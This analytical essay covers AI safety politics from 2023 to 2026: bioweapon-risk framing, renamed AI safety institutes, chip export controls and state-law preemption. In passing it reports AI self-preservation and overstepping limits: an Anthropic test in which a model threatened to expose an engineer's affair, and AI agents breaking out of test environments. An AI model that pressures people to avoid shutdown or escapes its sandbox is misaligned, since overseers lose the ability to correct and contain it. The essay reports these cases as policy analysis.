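In July 2023, two months after signing the Statement on AI Risk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon help unskilled people carry out a biological attack. Officials found this threat easier to act on than the idea of a machine escaping human control. Within two years, Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name.

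### Amodei's testimony

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) sorted AI risks by when Amodei expected them. Bias and misinformation were already present. In two to three years, AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Later, autonomous systems might escape control and threaten all of humanity. Amodei considered this last danger at least potentially real, but thought its "abstract and distant nature" made it hard for policymakers to approach. He suggested starting with "more imminent risks that serve as practice".

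This is frame bridging. Amodei tied a danger that many senators found strange to one that the government had worried about for decades, and he was open about why.

Amodei's evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. They found that chatbots could supply some of the specialist knowledge an attacker would need, but "incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from this to a substantial risk that, within two to three years, AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" unless companies added safeguards. He gave the senators only a coarse summary in public and offered them private briefings. The secrecy was reasonable because a full account might have helped an attacker, but it meant that the public had to trust a company's unpublished study and its extrapolation.

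Amodei asked for tighter control of advanced chips, compulsory safety tests for AI models before release and funding for research on testing. He used the biological threat to argue for tests that would put national security first but could also cover bias, child safety and a model's ability to escape control. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

The other two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, talked more about control. Bengio wanted international rules like those for nuclear technology, and Russell said that AI was harder to understand and control than other powerful technologies. But IBJ's headline, *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*, focused on Amodei's warning. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators from both parties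 shared his concern.

### Why officials found the threat familiar

Governments employ many people to find human enemies who intend harm, such as bioterrorists, but nobody in government had the job of finding a machine that deceives its operators. The bioterrorism warning also blames the terrorist. A company can therefore endorse it while admitting, at worst, that its product is insufficiently guarded, which is much more comfortable than admitting that it is racing recklessly.

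Officials who worried about AI and bioterrorism could also extend existing laws, whereas addressing loss of control required new ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons internationally, and the United States made possessing them a federal crime in 1990. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, Congress tightened controls on who could handle dangerous microbes.

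In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers argued that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these required "access to very sensitive knowledge". A company may know more than a ministry about how its model works, but it probably doesn't know more about weapons programmes.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the biological threat more detailed attention than loss of control. It described the models that worried the administration by three examples of what they might do: help non-experts with weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control by deception. It then gave weapons of mass destruction a section of their own, with tasks and deadlines for particular departments:

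- The Department of Homeland Security had to assess whether AI could help people make such weapons.
- The Department of Defense had to commission a study of AI and biological risks from the National Academies, which advise the government on science.
- The White House science office had to write screening rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA. Researchers with federal funding would have to buy from companies that followed them.

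The order also set a special reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold.

Amodei's testimony was not the only influence on the executive order. Officials had issued guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, and Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, had raised similar concerns about AI in the Senate four months before Amodei. Politico later reported that RAND had helped to draft the executive order, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The biological frame was backed by money and access, and it also fit the government's existing work.

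But the fit seems to have mattered once the government changed. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but he still called for the screening of DNA orders in his AI Action Plan of July 2025.

### The companies' thresholds

AI companies also wrote the biological threat into their own rules. In September 2023 Anthropic promised stronger safeguards for any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse. In December OpenAI set a threshold at roughly the point where a model could enable someone with basic training to create a biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024.

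Anthropic first switched on the stronger safeguards in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, 22 months after Amodei's testimony. They included filters that block dangerous biological content and better protection against theft of the model. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but did not claim that it had. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July for ChatGPT agent. Both companies first acted because of biological risk, although they also had thresholds for AI that acts autonomously.

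By then the biological threat mattered in its own right, not only as practice for something else. Even if engineers proved that AI would always obey people, it could still help a terrorist, so the companies would still need their filters. Frame bridging had become frame extension, because the companies had adopted the new concern as their own.

### Whether chatbots help novices

In trials that compare people with and without a chatbot, both groups can usually search the internet. RAND and OpenAI published early trials in January 2024, and Anthropic ran one on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it. Two larger studies followed in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested people at a computer, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested them in a laboratory.

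| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Small teams wrote attack plans, which experts then judged | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students answered questions, half of them with GPT-4 | Slightly better answers with GPT-4, but not statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Small groups wrote plans | Average score of 63% with Claude Opus 4, against 25% without |
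| *LLM Novice Uplift*, 2026 | Novices worked on hard biology problems at a computer | About four times as accurate with chatbots |
| *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance*, 2026 | 153 novices did practical laboratory work | About 5% completed the core tasks with chatbots, against about 7% without |

Chatbots had become far more useful for written work by 2025, but the laboratory trial found no clear benefit. The obvious explanation is that practical work needs skills that are hard to learn from written instructions.

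However, the laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks. The percentages represent four of 77 people with chatbots and five of 76 without, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on completing the whole set of tasks. When the researchers combined the results for individual tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74, which would mean that chatbots reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which today's models far surpass.

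These trials give some support to Amodei's warning but do not show that AI had filled in "all the missing pieces" by the time he predicted. They also cannot explain why the frame was adopted, because Biden signed his order three months before RAND or OpenAI published any results, and those results were mildly reassuring.

### Two institutes change their names

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced in June that his country's AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The governments described the work of the two institutes as follows:

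| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Misuse, including weapons and cyberattacks; harms to society, including bias; weak safeguards; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| United States | Risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; foreign AI systems; resistance to "burdensome" regulation abroad |

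The British change was smaller than the new name suggests. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The institute's founding document partly supports Hogarth because it included both safety and security in the institute's scope, but it also listed bias and discrimination among the subjects of the first tests.

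Loss of control was missing from the British announcement, but Kyle (2025) brought it back ten days later, when he told the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people. He said the government could not ignore these risks, and explained that other programmes in his department were handling bias.

The meaning of the work changed much more in the United States. In May 2024, the US Department of Commerce published the institute's strategy, declaring that "safety fosters innovation" and that beneficial AI depended on safety. ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) described a remit that included individual rights. A year later, in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national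 security". He told CAISI to test AI for threats and also to defend American companies against foreign rules. Carvao (2025) saw a continued commitment to standards, but a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

Nobody had to give up an old understanding of AI risk to accept the British renaming, so it was not a frame transformation. Kyle kept the bridge between AI risk and national security that the institute had relied on since 2023, but dropped bias from the AI risks it covered. Lutnick attempted a frame transformation, because anyone who accepted his statement had to stop seeing safety as a condition of innovation and start seeing much of what people had done in its name as an obstacle. CAISI's tests changed less than its purpose and still centred on weapons and cyberattacks.

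### Securitisation

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat that justifies breaking the normal rules of politics, for example through secrecy or conscription. A leader can attempt securitisation with a speech, but it succeeds only if the audience accepts the threat. The three were wary of securitisation because people who believe they face an emergency have less room to argue about priorities.

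Although extinction is as grave as any threat, officials more readily accepted a smaller one that they already knew. Even then, they took few exceptional measures. The British institute still could not block a model's release, and CAISI relies on voluntary agreements.

In the United States, though, AI testing has become more secretive. In August, Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had completed a framework for testing advanced models. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published it. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Unlike secrecy about how to make a weapon, which protects the public,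 secrecy about which tests a company must pass mostly protects the government and the company from criticism.

### What the security frame leaves out

Harms that look like an attack fit a security frame more easily than bias does, since a biased hiring system may have no enemy behind it and no single moment when the damage occurs. Britain moved its work on bias to programmes outside the AI Security Institute, which tests the most advanced models. The institute still studies some of the social harms on its original list, and has published large experiments on one of them, how chatbots persuade people.

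Loss of control is also at a disadvantage, especially in the United States. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", but nobody can demonstrate that a future model will escape control before someone builds it. Amodei's warning about biological threats was also an extrapolation, but it involved a recognisable kind of weapon.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that the standards themselves have become weaker. Their argument has four steps:

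1. With nuclear power and other dangerous technologies, elected governments and regulators decided how much risk the public would accept. Engineers then had to show that a particular system stayed within the limit.
2. Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI.
3. AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with their own thresholds, and have used talk of extinction and an arms race with China to justify adopting AI quickly.
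4. Armed forces may therefore approve systems that would fail the older tests.

They contrast the companies' thresholds with an engineering scale for safety systems. At the scale's highest level, a system must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies aim to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining catastrophe. The older method also examines one system in one setting, whereas a test of a model's general abilities cannot show that the model is safe to use for choosing targets.

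Khlaaf and Myers West consider fears of loss of control speculative, count them among the causes of the problem, and do not want them put back on the agenda. Their institute, AI Now, criticised the British renaming because of the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, which it took as a sign of growing interest in military uses of AI.

Their case is strongest on those military uses, where a hurried army could lower long-established engineering standards. It is weaker on bioterrorism, where Anthropic and OpenAI had no existing limit to loosen because no government had decided how much help a chatbot may give a terrorist. Still, both companies chose the limit, ran the tests and decided whether they had passed.

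### The case for keeping the testers

The counterargument is that the security frame allowed testing to continue under governments that disliked regulation. Three days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In that climate, an institute that tested whether AI could help people make biological weapons was easier to defend than one that tested for bias.

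CAISI survived but struggled. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that it had lost two leaders since April, one after four days, and asked about reports that officials had blocked it from publishing its assessments. CAISI still joined the British institute in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

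Britain is the better evidence for the reply. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, put the AI Security Institute's technical staff at over a hundred. The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office and describes its subject simply as "the risks posed by advanced AI".

In November 2026 the institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities might outrun people's ability to "oversee and control them". According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said it was highly uncertain about this but found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham responded by making human control of AI the core principle of Britain's plans for its G20 presidency. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026),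 from the Prime Minister's Office, he also asked companies to allow independent checks.

A body with "security" in its name brought loss of control to a prime minister's attention, much as Amodei had hoped that work on nearer risks would prepare governments for more distant ones. Events probably contributed more to this than the frame did. AI agents had broken out of test environments that year, and companies were using AI to build its successors. But someone in government had to understand what those events meant, and the renamed institute had the staff to do that, though nobody can know whether ministers would have closed it under its old name.

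## Chip export controls: where AI safety advocates and China hawks agreed

In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce stopped American companies from selling China the best chips for training AI. China hawks, who want the United States to stay well ahead of China in technology and military power, welcomed the decision. So did many AI safety advocates, for a different reason. Training a powerful model takes thousands of these chips and very few companies can make them, so a government that controls the chips has some say over who trains such models.

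### Agreement without shared reasons

In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of consensus an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a measure but not on the reasons for it. One of his examples is a law protecting endangered species, which people can support because they think we owe it to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended such agreements to AI researchers who were arguing over whether present or future harms mattered more.

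An agreement like this lasts only while both sets of reasons favour the same decision. On AI chips, they soon diverge:

| Decision | A hawk who wants to keep the American lead | A safety advocate who wants control over training, and more time |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the best chips to China | No | No |
| Limit what American companies may train | No, because it would waste the lead | Yes |
| Relax the controls if China limits its own AI | Probably not, because China could catch up | Yes, if inspectors can check |
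| Sell allies all the chips they want | Yes | Only if someone tracks how buyers use them |

Some AI safety advocates fear a Chinese lead in AI as much as China hawks do, while others think the controls make a treaty with China less likely.

### Four years of controls

The 2022 rule applied two tests to a chip. The first gave it a score:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

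Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the limit of 4,800. It also reached the second limit, which was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia slowed the A100's connections, renamed it the A800 and went on selling to China. In October 2023 the department dropped the second limit.

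| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations a second | Score | Connection speed (GB a second) | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Blocked in 2022 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Blocked in October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Blocked in April 2025, allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Allowed case by case after December 2025 |

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world with its AI diffusion rule. Eighteen allies could buy chips freely, while China and other adversaries remained cut off. About 120 countries in between each got a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips over three years. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Donald Trump's administration withdrew the rule in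 May, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would have stifled American innovation.

The Trump administration blocked Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the H200, whose performance score is more than three times the old limit, in return for 25 per cent.

The latest rule instead tightened the controls. Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data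 centres, according to unnamed sources in a Business Times report.

In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval first. The year before, they had left out a measure that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

### What safety researchers and funders contributed

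The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces US chip export controls largely to two sources, the first being "compute governance", the idea of governing AI through its computing power. The public record supports a weaker claim.

In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, with Jason Matheny as its director. Its researchers published detailed proposals for controlling chips and the machines that make them. Matheny and a colleague, Tarun Chhabra, joined the Biden White House in 2021, where Chhabra worked on technology and national security. So people from a center funded by a safety-minded donor held relevant posts when the government wrote the 2022 rule. It is conjecture that fear of uncontrolled AI influenced their work there. The government's stated reasons for the rule were China's military, weapons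 of mass destruction and surveillance. Weeks before the rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that America should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. The government had also been restricting the Chinese company Huawei since 2019, which suggests that hawks would have wanted controls anyway.

Nvidia's workaround is enough to explain why the US tightened the controls in 2023. The diffusion rule has clearer links to AI safety. Lennart Heim, who helped develop compute governance before moving to RAND, publicly analysed the rule, and Anthropic defended it. Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, stories that Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales". The rule's licence requirement for model weights used the same threshold of training operations as Biden's executive order on AI. None of this shows who drafted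 the rule or whose arguments persuaded them.

When Trump reopened chip sales to China, Anthropic opposed the decision unsuccessfully. Amodei compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, had told a Senate committee that chips and chipmaking tools were the most important controllable factor in whether China closed the gap. Chhabra (2025) also complained that the Biden administration, in which he had served, had acted too slowly.

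Heim and Janet Egan proposed in 2023 that cloud companies check who was renting large amounts of computing power. The remote-access rule of 2026 addresses the same gap, but hawks had also noticed it. The best case for safety advocates' influence is in Congress. Researchers at institutes with safety-minded donors worked out how a chip could report its location, and in May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, a prominent hawk, introduced a bill to require this. Cotton wanted to stop smuggling, while the researchers had also hoped that such chips could one day help verify an international agreement.

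### A bridge or a coalition

Cotton and the researchers did not need to share an explanation of AI risk, and a senator could vote for the bill without having heard of misalignment. They formed a coalition of convenience, whereas frame bridging requires someone to tell an audience that two concerns belong together.

In its statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, Anthropic wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead, the dangers of AI and the coming economic upheaval. In a later paper about two possible futures for 2028, Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment" and credited export controls with protecting their advantage in computing power.

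Anthropic soon went beyond frame bridging to frame extension by adopting the rivalry with China as a cause of its own. If engineers proved that AI would always obey its owners, the company would have even more reason to fear an obedient AI in the hands of the Chinese Communist Party.

Other people in the movement disliked it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the powers that Amodei thinks AI will confer, up to a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. It criticises him for treating these powers as a reason to help the United States gain them first.

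### If the rival must be beaten

Critics have a more serious objection to the race frame, which presents AI development as a contest that one nation must win. If nothing matters as much as beating China, anything that slows an American company helps China, and that includes safety tests. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". He finds three assumptions in it:

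1. A country that gets ahead in AI will stay ahead.
2. Regulation slows developers down considerably.
3. The extra speed improves national security by more than the missing safeguards harm it.

Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Against the second, he says clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. He thinks the third is the most dangerous, because a country without safeguards is more exposed to cyberattacks, biological weapons and, eventually, machines it cannot control. If every country reasons this way, all end up less safe.

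His evidence on companies comes mainly from March 2025, when the government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could weaken national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google described a "global AI competition" and wanted federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Amazon thought open markets served national security best.

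OpenAI used the same argument about copyright, presenting publishers and novelists as an obstacle to national security. It wrote that if Chinese developers could train on any data and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

These documents show how useful the race frame was to companies, but not that it persuaded anyone. The government had already announced that the plan's aim was American dominance, so a company that wanted a favour had good reason to mention it. Anthropic's submission also fits the charge less well than the others do. Anthropic asked for fewer barriers to deploying AI, as Abiri says, but it also wanted the government to be able to test powerful models quickly, and it favoured tighter chip controls.

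The race frame also did not reliably protect the chip controls. Google told the government that the diffusion rule could harm American competitiveness. Nvidia argued that a ban would push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips, whereas sales would keep them dependent on American technology. Trump's officials could accept that the race was real and still allow sales to China. In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) takes the sales as proof that the warnings about China are a "self-serving con". Hyams used to run the jobs website Indeed and now sits on the board of a group that funds political campaigns for AI safeguards. Greed would explain the sales, but so would a sincere belief in Nvidia's argument.

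### Spending a lead on caution

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully and still finish first.

Suppose that American companies are eight months ahead and pause for three:

remaining lead = lead − (length of pause × rival's relative speed)

If Chinese companies carry on at full speed, the lead shrinks from 8 months to 5. If they depend on American progress and slow to half speed, it shrinks to 6.5 months. Hyams thinks that much of their progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. He also cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Hyams made both points to discredit the race frame, but they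 also support Amodei's view that the United States has room for some caution.

This calculation depends on being able to measure a lead. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. He also asks what China would do if it saw an overwhelming American advantage coming. If nobody can say how large a lead is enough, hawks can always argue that it is too soon to slow down.

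### Calls to slow down in September 2026

In a June essay, Amodei had described export controls, transparency laws and data on jobs as "not enough" but all that had seemed possible. On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies had to give up some of the lead by slowing the pace at which they made models more capable, so that work on the risks could keep up. He still maintained that refusing to build AI at all would leave it to authoritarian powers.

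Opponents of Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown replied with the argument about China that his own company, Anthropic, had been making. Leavy (2026) titled one reply *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. *Hey Dario* (2026), from the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, nominated him as the country's most annoying chief executive and reported that people at OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had joined his call.

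The administration had taken its position earlier. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, South China Morning Post). Three days before Amodei's essay, he was quoted as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump said he had no concerns about extinction (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). According to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), he called the warnings a "hoax", while his officials were quietly split over whether to restrain AI.

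When the United States had a lead and a leading company proposed using some of it for caution, the hawks objected. This supports the critics of the race frame, but it does not entirely refute Amodei's argument, because the objection would have been harder to answer if Chinese companies had been equally advanced. It suggests that a lead helps with caution only if the people in charge want to be cautious, which export controls cannot ensure.

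### Trump and Xi at the White House

The two governments talked about AI despite the race frame. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing in May and agreed to open talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). A week after saying that nothing else would matter if China won, Bessent told Axios that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

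Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September for a three-day visit. Trump wrote online that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi spoke of keeping its development "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two governments established a China–US AI Dialogue, with its next session in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither government accepted a limit on its AI. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought working groups could stop problems from escalating.

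The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's list does not include this. On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence". Nine days later he called anyone who said "AI" the enemy, though Scribner (2026) pointed out that the White House still used the term.

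Whatever Trump intended, the new name is awkward for safety advocates, who had used "superintelligence" for a future machine that they thought nobody should build yet. If the word means all AI, their proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban chatbots.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. A Euronews headline summarised their positions: *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Yet Trump also told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called this "the lowest imaginable bar". The administration had accepted one narrow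 form of human control but still rejected the wider warning. The remote-access rule took effect the same week, and analysts told CNA that new chip curbs could strain the truce (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

### How Chinese sources describe the contest

Chinese officials present the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. At the United Nations in 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs". Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators were making a similar argument. They said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, and that more curbs would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient.

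Scholars at Fudan University (2026) thought the May summit had helped move AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for dialogue, and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

China has a race frame too. In 2018 Xi told officials to occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition between major powers. Abiri sees a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice in the July 2023 rules on generative AI. Regulators dropped the draft's general licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri concedes that his evidence on China is more circumstantial, because Beijing makes policy in private.

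Chinese officials publicly dismiss existential threats as American fearmongering, Thorbecke writes, but a government framework published in September 2026 added loss of control to its list of risks. Chinese companies are also starting to publish more about safety. Up to mid-September, developers had issued safety reports with only about 31 of 857 model releases (3.6 per cent). Since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report that includes outside tests, and DeepSeek has commissioned an assessment of whether its model could escape human control. Thorbecke thinks such work weakens the American argument that China makes it impossible to slow down. It does show that Chinese companies take some of the same dangers seriously. But American hawks will notice first that none of these companies has offered to slow down.

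## Widening the frame to children, jobs and local harms

Chip controls won AI safety advocates allies in Washington but gave ordinary voters no reason to care. From 2024, several groups founded to prevent a catastrophe also campaigned about deepfakes, teenagers' use of chatbots, jobs and data centres. This frame extension brought them into a coalition that stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws. But politicians have since found it easy to exempt child protection laws while still trying to override laws on catastrophic risk.

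### Who widened the frame, and why

Advocates took up deepfakes first. In February 2024 Andrew Critch organised an open letter, signed by Yoshua Bengio among others, that demanded criminal penalties for people who knowingly create harmful deepfakes and liability for software developers whose safeguards are too easy to get around. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI also campaigned against deepfakes that year. Developer liability suited people worried about catastrophe, because a legislature that held developers responsible for a fake video might later hold them responsible for more serious harms.

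The youth organisation Encode went in the opposite direction. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020 to fight a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. By 2024 it was co-sponsoring SB 1047, the catastrophic-risk bill that Newsom vetoed.

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that his "primary concern is x-risk", meaning existential risk, but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants advocates to approach families whose members each encounter AI differently, such as one where the father dislikes his employer's new AI policy, a company is building a data centre behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT.

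Alex McCoy, of the political group Humans First, favors a wider frame because he thinks AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with large groups of voters. He also thinks threats to jobs, privacy and children have the same cause, a few billionaires whom nobody can hold to account. Trippenbach and colleagues recommended a similar change because messages about everyday harms had done better in their test.

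If engineers proved that AI would always stay under human control, McCoy would still have a reason to fight billionaires, while Sherman would lose the concern that his other issues are meant to lead people to. Voters may not care about this difference, but it matters when a legislator offers a coalition half of what it asked for.

### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Donald Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, rewrote the ban as a condition on funding. States that enforced such laws would have risked losing federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

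The opponents agreed on little else. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, spoke up for children, musicians and the states. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (2025), she cited Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects artists from AI copies of their voices, and argued that states had every right to act until Congress did. Before the vote, 37 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had opposed the ban on state AI laws. Other Republican dissenters warned of deepfakes, lost jobs and an attack on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

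Among Democrats, Maria Cantwell defended state consumer protection laws. Ed Markey said Congress would not sell out "our kids and local communities" to enrich technology billionaires. Common Sense Media (2025), which campaigns on children's use of technology, objected that the ban would have forced states to choose between broadband money and safety laws.

Arguments about catastrophe played a smaller part. Dario Amodei wrote in The New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so fast, and described a test in which Anthropic's own model threatened to expose an engineer's affair. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the budget bill without noticing the clause, said that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Blackburn's article did not mention loss of control.

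Just before the vote, Blackburn and Cruz reached a compromise that would cut the ban to five years and exempt some state laws (Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). States could protect artists' voices and children online if their laws did not impose an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI (Insurance Journal, 2025). Cantwell attacked the deal as "Section 230 on steroids", a reference to the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Blackburn then withdrew from the deal, saying the language was unacceptable to the people who most needed protection. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Cruz voted with the majority, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

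The state laws were less safe than the vote margin suggests. In PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, Cruz says the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was right, the ban nearly survived because the compromise addressed the arguments about children and artists, at least on paper. AI safety advocates were lucky that Blackburn distrusted the wording, because a state that regulated the most powerful models would still have risked its funding under the compromise.

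### Later attempts to override the states

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating new language, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order in December that created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's.

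The privacy group EPIC replied each time that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before a judge had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

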